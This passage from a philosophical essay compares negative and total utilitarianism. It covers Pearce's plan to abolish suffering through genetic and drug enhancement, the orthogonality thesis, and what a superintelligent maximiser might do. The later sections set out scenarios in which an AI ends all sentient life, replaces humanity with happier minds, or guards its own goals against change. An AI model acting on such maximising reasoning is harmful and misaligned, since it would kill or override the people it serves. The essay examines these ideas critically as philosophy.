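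The example in the table shows why. Suppose a policy halves the suffering in the poor future, from 20 to 10. Expected suffering falls from 19 to 10, and the break-even weight rises from 53 to about 101. For someone with a weight of 60, the expected value of survival rises from −131 to 409, so they now have reason to protect a civilisation they previously had reason to regret. For a total utilitarian, it rises only from 990 to 999. This gain of 9 is slightly smaller than the 9.9 they would gain from a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

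Gloor also concentrates on the worst outcomes because they could be so much worse than the typical one. If a few disasters account for most of the expected suffering, preventing one of them could achieve more than removing the ordinary suffering from a typical future. Such disasters may also be easier to prevent than a utopia is to build, because avoiding an AI with a reversed goal or a war between AIs requires getting certain things right rather than almost everything. But the worst outcomes are probably unlikely, and there is little direct evidence about how to prevent them.

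In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, Gloor describes most efforts to reduce extinction risk as unpromising for downside-focused views, but makes an exception for AI alignment. A pandemic that killed everyone might leave this part of the universe empty for a very long time, whereas a misaligned superintelligence that did so would probably settle space, perhaps with vast numbers of suffering subroutines. Preventing that kind of extinction changes who settles the universe, so even someone who would have preferred that nobody settled it can value alignment as a way to reduce suffering.

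## How enhancing mood and intelligence bears on suffering

Pearce thinks that suffering will keep returning as long as each generation inherits a nervous system that evolved to produce it. He therefore wants to change the nervous system, first in humans and later in other animals, which he calls the abolitionist project. He also hopes that enhanced people's intelligence will include understanding how others feel. Raising mood could reduce suffering directly by making minds unable to suffer, while raising intelligence could help only if the more intelligent minds care about those who still suffer.

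### Raising the set point

After good or bad luck, people's moods tend to drift back towards their usual level. This drift is called the hedonic treadmill, and the level they return to is their hedonic set point. In *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, the Substack writer reductholism distinguishes the two. If people always return to the same set point, a bigger house will do them little lasting good, but with a higher set point they could keep adapting as they do now and still feel better nearly all the time.

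Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes Pearce's programme as using drugs in the short term and perhaps genetic engineering later. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) describes how parents would first screen embryos, then use gene therapy and enhancement, and eventually design a child's genome. Adults would edit their own genes and take drugs made for the purpose. Because few parents would choose a depressive child, Pearce expects their choices to raise mood set points from one generation to the next. For wild animals he proposes gene drives, engineered genes that pass to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so can spread even when they put their carriers at a disadvantage.

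In 2012 Pearce thought the gains from redesigning embryos would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In his manifesto *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, dated July 2026, he says AI could bring the goal within reach later this century and beyond, though he remains personally pessimistic. In a new preface to his 2007 essay on the project, Pearce (2026) admits that the original was perhaps too confident about the pace of change.

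The manifesto calls for offering screening and editing to all prospective parents, but also says that all babies should be selected and edited. Pearce told William Joy in a 2025 interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, that the old genomes will persist unless every prospective parent accepts editing. A voluntary programme would therefore probably leave some people able to suffer, and a complete one would need either compulsion or wider agreement than any in history.

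According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, Pearce wants "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", not the same intense pleasure for everyone all the time. If human feelings now run from −10 to +10, he imagines descendants whose feelings run from +70 to +100. Burning a hand would still feel worse than eating a good meal, but neither would feel bad.

Raising the value of every experience by the same amount might remove suffering while leaving most choices unchanged. Suppose a burn is now worth −8, an ordinary moment 0 and a good meal +8. Adding 85 to each gives 77, 85 and 93. The differences stay the same, so a being that always chose the better-feeling option would make the same choices. It would even accept the same gambles, because adding 85 to every outcome adds 85 to every average. The exception is choices about how much life to have, because an extra hour that would make a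 life worse at −8 would make it better at 77.

Nobody knows whether brains could work this way. Pain may protect people partly because they can't ignore it, and a fall from 85 to 77 would have to interrupt them just as effectively. If it did so by making them crave a return to 85, they would still be suffering according to Gloor's tranquilism, so to avoid suffering on that view, the fall would have to guide behaviour without causing craving.

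Genes also have more than one effect. Pearce describes mice with extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. They learned better but were more sensitive to pain, so in this case greater intelligence came with a greater capacity to suffer. He imagines someone making the same change and then compensating with a variant of SCN9A, a gene that regulates pain. He expects accidents, and thinks proper trials will be very hard to run because they would take decades and almost everyone is genetically unique. He defends editing on the grounds that every conception is already an untested genetic experiment. That is true, but it doesn't make editing safe, and he concedes that the argument can also be used against editing.

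### Why a negative utilitarian wants bliss

Pearce (2019) argues in *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* that people who care only about suffering should share the goal of those who care about happiness, and aim for superhuman happiness rather than just calm contentment for everyone. Negative utilitarians want to abolish disappointment too. So if a policy that sounds negative utilitarian would disappoint you even slightly, then, other things being equal, it isn't the one they should favour. A future of superhuman happiness disappoints fewer people than one of mild contentment.

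The argument works only while someone can still be disappointed. Once people had lost that capacity, a population at +1 would contain no more suffering than a population at +100. Pearce could then favor the +100 population by appealing to lexical negative utilitarianism, which uses happiness to break ties, and he accepts that label in the 2025 interview. But in the same answer he says that preventing experience below zero is all that ethically matters, which implies that neither population is better.

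| Future | H | S | Total view | Absolute negative view | Lexical negative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 4th | joint 1st | 3rd |
| Contentment | 10 | 0 | 3rd | joint 1st | 2nd |
| Bliss | 1,000 | 0 | 1st | joint 1st | 1st |
| Bliss after a hard transition | 1,000 | 5 | 2nd | 4th | 4th |

All three views rank painless bliss first or joint first. But Pearce expects suffering to last for at least several more centuries, so the realistic future is the one in the last row, which total utilitarians rank second and negative utilitarians rank below an empty world. In the manifesto, Pearce calls himself a "button-pressing negative utilitarian", and he tells Joy that destroying all life would be easier than reprogramming the biosphere. He also says that he doesn't plan to act on this view and that the world has no off switch. His agreement with total utilitarians therefore depends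 on there being no painless way to end all life.

Total utilitarians have their own reason to support the programme, because raising moods would leave fewer people with a motive to end life. In 2012 Pearce warned that compassionate negative utilitarians with skills in bioweapons or AI might one day try to do so, and in 2019 he added that some suicidally depressed people would take the rest of the world with them if they could. He doesn't estimate how much raising moods would reduce existential risk.

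### The evidence on set points

Researchers estimate how much genes account for differences in happiness by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. In a Finnish sample that included 3,731 identical pairs and 8,135 fraternal pairs, life satisfaction correlated at 0.30 within identical pairs and 0.15 within fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 30%.

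*Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) pooled such studies and estimated heritability at 36% for well-being, from 55,974 people, and 32% for life satisfaction, from 47,750. Estimates in the individual studies ranged from 0 to 64%. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* cites another pooled estimate of 40% and explains that there is no single true figure, because heritability varies with culture, age and the kind of well-being. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* cites a study of separated twins that estimated heritability at 40–55% for positive and negative emotionality, which may be closer to what Pearce means by mood.

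These figures describe differences between people, so a heritability of 36% doesn't mean that genes supply 36% of anyone's happiness, and it doesn't limit what editing could achieve. Height is strongly heritable, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller. The twin studies give Pearce some support by suggesting that genetic variants affecting well-being exist. They don't identify those variants and can't show what would happen far above the present human range of well-being.

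Set points also seem less fixed than the name suggests. Bartels reports that people's life satisfaction scores correlate at 0.84 with their scores up to a month later, 0.54 after four years and 0.24 after sixteen. If an unchanging genetic influence explained 32% of the differences between people throughout, the sixteen-year correlation should be at least 0.32, unless other influences tended to reverse. The gap may mean little because the figures come from different samples, but genetic influences may also change with age. Bartels adds that whatever stability there is comes mainly from genes.

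People therefore seem to inherit tendencies in mood that their circumstances can shift for years at a time. Pearce's genetic methods could still help, but this also suggests that lasting changes in circumstances can do more good than a strict treadmill theory implies. The correlations don't show how fully people adapt to any particular event.

### A woman who feels little pain

Pearce often mentions people who are almost always cheerful without being manic, including Jo Cameron, a woman in Scotland. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case. At 66 she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Doctors who investigated learned that she had also gone without painkillers for a broken wrist and dental work. Very hot chillies gave her only a pleasant glow. She scored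 zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she had never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

She has a common genetic variant that weakens the enzyme FAAH, and a small deletion in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of the people she was compared with. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, feels somewhat less pain than usual, while her mother and daughter, who lack the deletion, feel pain normally.

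The case shows that a person can feel little pain or anxiety and still lead an active life into her seventies. It also supports the objection that pain protects. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed a burn, and her hip had degenerated badly without hurting. Pearce can reply that he would keep nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and remove only the unpleasantness. But her case provides no evidence for that crucial part of his plan, because she lacks much of the warning itself. Nobody has yet shown that a pleasant warning can replace a painful one.

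Habib and colleagues describe only one patient, and her happiness may have causes other than the mutations. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. A single dose of morphine after her hip replacement still caused two days of severe nausea and vomiting. Nausea and the pain of a burn depend on different mechanisms, so abolishing suffering would take many separate changes.

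Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, made a similar deletion in human kidney cells and found that it roughly halved the activity of the FAAH gene. In the patient's own cells, they found unusual activity across a network of genes. Companies have spent over twenty years developing drugs that block FAAH, but by 2023 none had reached the clinic, and one had proved lethal in a trial because it also affected other targets. Pearce's first, pharmacological step may be no easier than the genetic one.

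### Contentment and striving

Critics also worry that happy people would stop trying, which is a reasonable worry if the pleasure is uniform. Pearce mentions starving rats that would not cross an electrified grid for food but did cross it to stimulate their own brains' reward systems. An animal that can get the greatest reward directly has little reason to do anything else.

On the shifted scale, by contrast, a being at 80 would still gain by moving to 90. Jo Cameron's life fits this, though her good mood, which leaves her fit and talkative, doesn't show what a person ten times happier would be like. Pearce himself sees a danger that a civilisation could get stuck in a merely wonderful life and never look for a better one. A total utilitarian might count that as an enormous loss, while a negative utilitarian wouldn't mind.

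The worry is more serious when it concerns other people. Many reformers act because something distresses them. If enhancement removed that distress before its causes were gone, people who felt wonderful might do less for animals in factory farms or for those who had not been enhanced. People would then have to act compassionately without feeling distress, and the happy temperaments Pearce admires aren't evidence that they would.

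### Whether the enhanced person is someone else

In the 2025 interview, Pearce says that raising a set point needn't change anyone's values or relationships, but admits that this is the homely story he tells conservative audiences. The manifesto dismisses such reassurance as "just verbiage". He says that vastly greater intelligence would transform a person beyond recognition, which conflicts with the promise of an indefinitely long life. Great happiness would do the same once the miserable memories had gone. He compares this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners replace every plank. He concludes, "You'll become a different creature", but thinks it doesn't matter.

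Whether an enhanced being is still the same person doesn't matter to a total or negative utilitarian, because total happiness and suffering don't depend on who experiences them. It does matter on a person-affecting view, and to almost anyone deciding whether to be enhanced. If the happy being isn't me, I have died and left a fortunate successor rather than gained a long and blissful life.

How worrying this is depends on the size and speed of the change. Someone who recovers from depression may say she feels like a different person, but her friends don't think the old one has died. She keeps her memories and most of her projects, and she can compare her life now with her life before. Raising a low set point to that of today's happiest people looks more like her recovery than like replacing one person with another. The objection seems much stronger against the superhuman stages, where, by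 Pearce's account, almost nothing familiar would survive.

This argument has less force for embryos, which have no memories or plans to lose. Editing an embryo arguably gives the same future child a better life. Screening selects a different child, so on the simple person-affecting view it doesn't benefit that child, though a negative utilitarian would still count the reduced suffering as an improvement.

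### From understanding pain to caring about it

An enhanced population might be happy and still indifferent to everyone else. Pearce's answer is full-spectrum superintelligence. He thinks IQ tests measure only one part of intelligence, the rule-following and mathematical part, and leave out others, such as taking another being's perspective and telling what is important from what is trivial. His argument that a complete intelligence would be benevolent has four steps:

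1. Intelligence includes representing the world accurately.
2. Other beings' experiences are part of the world, and so is the badness of their pain.
3. Nobody represents a pain fully without grasping how it feels from the inside.
4. Anyone who grasps it that way will be moved to prevent it, as they would if it were their own.

Pearce finds a hint of what this might be like in mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which seeing someone get hurt can feel like being hurt oneself. A person with this condition could hardly enjoy stabbing people. Pearce grants that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care, but he regards this as a failure to understand what that suffering is.

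He most needs to defend the fourth step. Someone who feels another's pain has a reason to make the feeling stop, but looking away may work as well as helping. He also needs to show that such a mind would weigh everyone's pain impartially, not just the pain it directly encounters. If he replies that a mind that doesn't do this isn't full-spectrum, he has made benevolence part of the definition, and a mind could then be extremely capable without being full-spectrum.

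The two halves of Pearce's programme also conflict. A being that can't feel pain can't feel someone else's pain as its own. Seeing an injury might lower its mood from 85 to 77, which could prompt it to help, but it wouldn't learn what agony is like. Pearce now predicts that blissful superintelligences would choose not to understand suffering at all, which makes the third step hard to reconcile with the world he hopes for.

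He doesn't apply the argument to digital computers because he thinks consciousness depends on quantum effects in living brains. On his view, a digital machine could fill the universe with bliss or agony without understanding what it was doing. He calls this a minority view. One well-known objection is that such effects would vanish in a warm brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. If he is wrong, digital minds might understand suffering too, but step four would still need a defence.

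### Learning what to want

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) makes an argument that applies to machines whether or not they feel anything. He begins with the paperclip maximiser. Its programmers could not specify in advance everything that counts as a paperclip, such as whether to include staples, clips too small to hold paper, or clips in a world with no paper left. The machine would therefore have to work out for itself what its goal was.

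Petersen proposes that a machine could learn a final goal by seeking coherence, as people do. They often begin with a vague aim, such as happiness, and make it more definite by fitting it together with everything else they believe and want. One objection is that if the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's answer is that coherence can guide the change but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

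He then argues that coherence extends across time, since planning well means cooperating with one's later selves. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a similar woman, Hortense, who books a painful operation for next Tuesday without enough anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

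Petersen thinks no sharp line separates a later self from a descendant for software, which can copy and rewrite itself. An AI that makes paperclips and wants its successors to carry on its goals would see that it is itself the successor of its designers, who wanted paperclips for holding paper. The designers' goals grew out of other people's. As the AI fits all these goals together, it ends up reasoning about everyone's aims at once, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethics is.

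The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. A machine that wants its present goal achieved has a reason to pass that goal on, but no similar reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced it. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many use contraception without any sense of incoherence. Petersen also mentions the objection, made to a related argument, that someone could coherently want to maximise suffering.

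Even if the argument works, a machine that respects people's goals might not minimise suffering, since those goals include cheap meat. The conclusion would favour animals only if the machine also gave weight to what animals want. Petersen does speak of the goals of "all creatures", but in his account the machine is connected to those goals through its human designers.

Petersen puts the probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He lists five claims that he thinks Bostrom already accepts and adds a sixth, about predecessors. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give 30% overall. At 70% each, the overall probability would be 12%. He also admits that his argument has a gap. A goal simple enough to program exactly, such as making a paperclip of one precise alloy, shape and size, would not have to be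 learned, and a machine that pursued it might be as dangerous as anyone feared.

### Converging on a purpose

In *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, Tim Mulgan suggests another way values could change. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. A superintelligence that tried to understand the universe completely might discover a god, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and this might lead it to abandon its earlier goals. Different superintelligences would then come to want the same things.

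Mulgan offers this as a possibility that nobody can yet rule out. To turn it into a prediction, someone would have to show that the universe has such a purpose, that a superintelligence could find it, and that finding it would change the superintelligence's goals. Someone concerned with suffering would also have to show that the purpose is related to welfare.

He stresses that convergence might not favour humans, though people who expect it usually assume it will. The god that superintelligences discovered might care nothing for us. He also worries that attempts to build friendly machines could backfire. He argues that a machine can reliably look after people only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and feelings, which requires it to be a rational agent. But if rational agents converge, such a machine might one day conclude that humans don't matter. Pearce reaches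 a similar conclusion by a different argument. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to continue in their present form, and says it might convert a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

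The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it had nothing we would call a belief or a desire. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's man is irrational about Tuesdays, and says only that such a man could still be excellent at planning. Petersen responds with the example of Hortense, whose plans keep conflicting with each other, but her case counts against goals that change every week, not against a horrible goal that stays the same.

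Much of the disagreement between Pearce and Bostrom disappears once they define their terms. Bostrom can accept Pearce's claim that a mind with no feelings is missing an important part of reality and still hold that it may be better than any human at achieving its goals. Pearce accepts this about digital machines. So far he has mostly shown that a powerful agent without feelings would be ignorant, and he still has to show that this ignorance would make it unable to compete.

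Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is literally false. An agent that badly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would be useless. He defends a narrower claim that leaves out such cases. Anyone who denies it, he argues, must accept that for some goal, a society with huge resources, a million years and every motive to build an efficient machine with that goal would fail.

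His best argument is that if people could build an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately predicts the results of different actions, someone could attach it to an ordinary agent with any goal. The agent could ask the oracle which action would best serve that goal, so the pair would act like a superintelligence with that goal. To reject this argument, a critic has to explain why kind agents could use superhuman prediction but cruel or indifferent ones could not. An AI that improved itself would also have a reason to protect its current goals from change, which is a further problem for claims that goals inevitably converge.

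Armstrong also points out that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humane Darwin and the vindictive Newton to Shirō Ishii, who ran lethal experiments on prisoners. These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, though they are too few to establish whether the two tend to go together in people.

Bostrom and Armstrong also need to defend a further step to conclude that an actual superintelligence is likely to be dangerous, because showing that an agent could exist doesn't show that anyone will build it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) carefully states the thesis as the claim that great capability doesn't *guarantee* any particular final goal. Turning that claim into a probability requires knowing how developers choose and train their systems. Armstrong agrees that his arguments don't prove the thesis for the machines people could build, though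 he thinks they make it more likely.

Some recent critics think real systems are evidence against the thesis. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), language models show consistently high moral understanding and so are much less prone to exploit badly worded instructions, although their goals may still generalise wrongly in new situations. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to improve how robots behave, suggests from its data that general intelligence naturally brings common sense. These findings make the crude paperclip story less plausible as a forecast. But language models learn from human writing, and developers train them to behave well, so their good answers may reflect this training rather than intelligence itself. Someone can also understand a moral rule without caring about it, as Pearce's sociopaths illustrate.

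*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis on different grounds. It argues that evolved organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence is full of values from the start. This is probably right about animals, but those values mainly concern the organism's own survival. A wolf, for example, may have no values that help the deer.

### Enhancing people and building machines

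The orthogonality thesis is less alarming for enhanced humans than for machines, because most people already dislike suffering. Greater intelligence could therefore reduce suffering without making anyone kinder, for instance by making meat grown from cells cheaper. It could also help people find cheaper ways to confine animals, and it would give the minority who enjoy cruelty better tools. Pearce quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months, and raising everyone's IQ would bring more people above that minimum.

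People could also try to strengthen concern for others directly. Pearce considers MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people feel affectionate but wears off quickly and may damage the brain. He also considers oxytocin, a hormone that increases trust, but notes that it could leave users open to exploitation and, by strengthening bonds within a group, make them less friendly to outsiders. Letting everyone read each other's minds might just start more quarrels. He concludes that warmth has to come with an impartial understanding of who can suffer, which no drug supplies.

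Machines have no such starting point unless somebody provides it. Bostrom thinks that a digital copy of a person's brain might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent, but he warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. For any other design, Armstrong's advice to find out what the machine's goals are, rather than infer them from its intelligence, seems right even if Petersen's 30% is too low. Petersen himself thinks people should be very careful.

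Enhanced humans would need monitoring too, because people's values can change. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Someone who edits her own mood, memory and ambition over several decades may lose her concern for others without deciding to, and because she would feel good, she might have no reason to notice.

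## What a powerful maximiser would do under each view

A strict negative utilitarian and a total utilitarian might both give money to treat malaria. Neither can do anything drastic, so their disagreement makes little practical difference. An agent that could reshape the universe would have many more options, and the best one according to its formula might seem terrible to almost everyone else.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, when they must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that follows orders so exactly that it might polish a dish until it was as thin as paper. They argue that a superintelligence, like the genie, could reach its goals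 by unforeseen methods and might lack the common sense people use to recognise when an instruction has gone wrong.

Philosophers often test moral theories with cases such as a button that painlessly kills everyone. A theory's defenders can dismiss the button as unrealistic only if the agent following the theory couldn't build one. A maximiser also has no reason to stop early. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine that maximises paperclips won't stop after making a certain number.

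Suppose such an agent could choose among five futures. The numbers are invented, with H for total happiness and S for total suffering.

| Option | H | S | Positive: H | Total: H − S | Negative: −S | Weighted: H − 60S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 10 | 100 | 90 | −10 | −500 |
| Keep everyone and make them blissful | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 9,999 | −1 | 9,940 |
| End all sentient life painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
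| Replace everyone by the fastest method | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | −20,000 | −200,000 |
| Replace everyone by the cleanest method | 900,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 899,990 | −10 | 899,400 |

The positive and total views favour the fastest replacement, the weighted view favours the one that causes the least suffering, and the negative view favours ending all life. Everyone alive today dies under all four. Other numbers would often give the same result, because humans are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce happiness, and any future with people in it will probably contain some suffering.

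### Ending all sentient life

Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Without it, the people now alive would certainly suffer at least a little before they died. Using it would therefore reduce suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought anyone else would call this wicked. He argued that Popper's call to resist tyranny would not rule out the weapon, because tyranny is bad for the misery it causes in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer.

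The same reasoning applies to killing one person. On the strict view, a painless death benefits the victim, and Smart suggested that a state could issue licences for murder as long as the killings caused no wider disorder.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, notes that Ingemar Hedenius raised an earlier version of the objection in Swedish in 1955, against his own view that some evils are too bad for any good to counterbalance. Knutsson also explains why Smart's weapon might not minimise suffering. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals and nobody left to help them. Even if every animal died, sentient life could evolve again.

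Besides firing the weapon, a sufficiently powerful negative utilitarian agent would therefore have to stop sentient life from returning to Earth and end it on any other planet it could reach. It couldn't switch itself off until it was sure that suffering would never start again, so it might spend billions of years guarding a universe empty of sentient life.

Eduard von Hartmann argued in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) that it would be useless for humanity simply to die out. He believed a single blind will underlies everything and always produces more pain than pleasure. If people stopped having children, the will would create another species like us and the misery would begin again. Hartmann thought the purpose of consciousness was to end this process. He expected intelligent beings to gradually recognise every hope of happiness as an illusion, until they willed the end of existence.

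Hartmann set three conditions for humanity to succeed in ending existence. Most of the will active in the world would have to be present in humanity, people would have to long for non-existence strongly enough to act on it, and they would have to be able to communicate well enough to decide together. The whole cosmos would then vanish. If humanity failed, beings on another planet might succeed. Until then, he wanted people to devote themselves to life, and he condemned individual suicide as selfish.

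Hartmann offers no evidence that a shared decision could make matter disappear. His idea that minds will prefer non-existence once they understand life well enough is more durable, but the orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt it. Learning that life contains more pain than pleasure would sway only a mind that already cared about pain.

### A benevolent machine that opposes birth

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that reaches a similar conclusion without Hartmann's metaphysics. Its makers have solved the alignment problem, so it respects human interests and values. It reasons as follows:

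1. Biological creatures almost never achieve a positive or even neutral balance of experience, and evolution has made them unable to see this.
2. Suffering is not just the opposite of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a loss of control. People's moral intuitions dimly reflect this, so preventing suffering is implicitly a higher value for them than creating joy.
3. Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence.
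4. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

Metzinger says this is not a prediction and gives it no probability. He distinguishes anti-natalism, the view that it is bad to bring new people into existence, from a demand to kill those already alive. The machine might only ask people to stop having children, but he expects humanity would declare war on it anyway.

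The argument depends heavily on its first step, the premise that nearly all lives are worse than nothing. If that were true, a total utilitarian would also prefer that no new lives began. Metzinger accepts that the premise might be false, or that people could make it false. In what he calls Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps people redesign their brains so that their lives become worth living. But he adds that wild animals would still suffer even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas".

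Metzinger says people resist the conclusion because of existence bias, a tendency to do almost anything to go on existing. But evolution gave animals both a drive to survive and an aversion to pain, because both helped them to reproduce. If that origin casts doubt on the wish to live, it may also cast doubt on the wish to avoid pain, which then needs a separate defence. A hedonist can answer that pain feels bad whatever its origin, but that may not satisfy someone who thinks people's goals matter as well as their feelings.

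In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor takes life goals seriously, although he sees merit in the idea of existence bias. His main objection is that people must decide what they mean by ethics before they can ask a machine to work it out. If the machine inferred people's values from their choices, it could never conclude that those choices were biased. If it worked out what people would want after more reflection, it would have to resolve their inconsistencies, and there are several ways to do that. Its makers would therefore have to decide beforehand whether it may treat the wish to go on living as a mistake.

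### Replacing everyone with something happier

Muehlhauser and Helm think a machine told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasant experience it could have. This is hedonium, though they don't use the word. A total utilitarian should welcome it if the copies really are happy and nothing else produces more welfare from the same resources.

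The outcome would depend on how the programmers defined pleasure. Some neuroscientists describe it as a gloss that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine that maximised this gloss in humans could rewire people to feel ecstatic while they lay motionless on the ground. If the definition included any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds that each increased a number as far as possible. Such minds might feel nothing, in which case a total utilitarian would also consider them worthless.

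Changing the goal from pleasure to satisfied desires wouldn't necessarily help. People's desires conflict, so it may be easier to make everyone want nothing except to lie on the ground than to build a world that satisfies the desires they already have. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of these futures as evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify.

In the Repugnant Conclusion, large numbers also make up for low quality of life. In Parfit's original version, which Arrhenius (2013) quotes in *Repugnant Conclusion*, at least ten billion people have excellent lives. According to Mogensen, Parfit later pictured lives barely worth living as those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun.

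Suppose an excellent life scores 100, a life barely worth living scores 1, and a tortured life scores −1,000.

| Population | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion excellent lives | 10 billion × 100 | 1 trillion |
| Two trillion barely good lives | 2 trillion × 1 | 2 trillion |
| Ten billion tortured lives and twelve trillion barely good ones | −10 trillion + 12 trillion | 2 trillion |

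A total utilitarian should prefer either of the last two populations to the first. The last one illustrates the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If tortured lives had 60 times the weight, they would count for −600 trillion, and the last population would need more than 601 trillion barely good lives to be better than the ten billion excellent ones. Bostrom estimates that a single star could power 10²⁵ minds, so an agent that could settle the universe could support far more lives than that.

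A maximiser of total welfare would create barely good lives only if they produced more welfare than other uses of the same resources. Suppose it has 1,000 units of energy, and an excellent life takes 10 units and is worth 100. It could support 100 excellent lives, worth 10,000 in total. If a barely good life is worth 1 and takes 0.05 units, the same energy supports 20,000 of them, worth 20,000. But if each takes 0.2 units, the total is only 5,000, and the maximiser should choose the excellent lives. It would never add tortured lives for their own sake, but it would tolerate them as a by-product if preventing them would lower total welfare.

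### Whether the two charges are parallel

Many people reject negative utilitarianism because it would permit killing everyone, and adopt total utilitarianism instead. Knutsson argues that this is a mistake, since total utilitarianism also permits killing everyone whenever that would lead to more welfare. He compares five cases in which someone can kill everyone. Dale Jamieson described this objection to total utilitarianism, the replacement argument, in 1984, but philosophers have rarely mentioned it since.

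| Case | What would happen otherwise | View that permits the killing |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Life continues, with some suffering | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | A paradise continues, with perhaps only mild and brief suffering | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | The future contains more suffering than happiness | Total |
| Suboptimal Earth | Life continues, with slightly less total welfare than replacements would have | Total |
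| Suboptimal Paradise | A paradise without suffering continues, with slightly less total welfare than replacements would have | Total |

The views sometimes differ on whether to kill everyone and replace them. If the replacements would have much more happiness but also slightly more suffering, a total utilitarian should do it and a negative utilitarian should not.

Knutsson finds the total view's implications worse. People already accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet ends an injured animal's pain or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to make room for happier ones seems much harder to justify. But the vet's patient has little to look forward to except pain, and the police officer shoots the attacker, whereas the ruler in Smart's example kills people who have threatened nobody and mostly want to live. In Paradise with Suffering, the killing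 might prevent only a few headaches.

Knutsson also replies that most sentient beings fare terribly, especially animals in farms and in the wild. He cites two experts who, on a scale from −10 to 10, gave caged laying hens −8 and −7 but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8, so his claim is far from certain. He also denies that positive welfare exists, saying that his own best moments have brought relief or excitement but nothing above neutral. If he is right, a painless death takes no happiness from its victims, but readers who think they have been happy will not be persuaded.

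The comparison also depends on why someone objects to Smart's ruler. The objection that nobody may kill innocent people to improve the world applies to both views. But total utilitarians have a good answer to the objection that the ruler leaves a universe with no joy in it, because they count that loss as enormous. Knutsson is therefore right about killing, which is what he set out to discuss, but total utilitarians still have a reason to reject the negative utilitarian preference for an empty world.

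A superintelligence could almost always find better replacements for everyone. This weakens the defence total utilitarians might offer that their view would rarely permit killing everyone because such replacements are rarely available.

Under present conditions, neither negative nor total utilitarianism clearly recommends trying to kill everyone. Utilitarians of both kinds have strong reasons to cooperate with others, and a failed attempt could make things much worse. Knutsson thinks that AI is one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction, but it might then create far more sentient beings. A negative utilitarian should fear that result, while a total utilitarian will probably do better by developing AI carefully and peacefully. Knutsson guesses that the two views are about equally likely to recommend killing everyone at some point.

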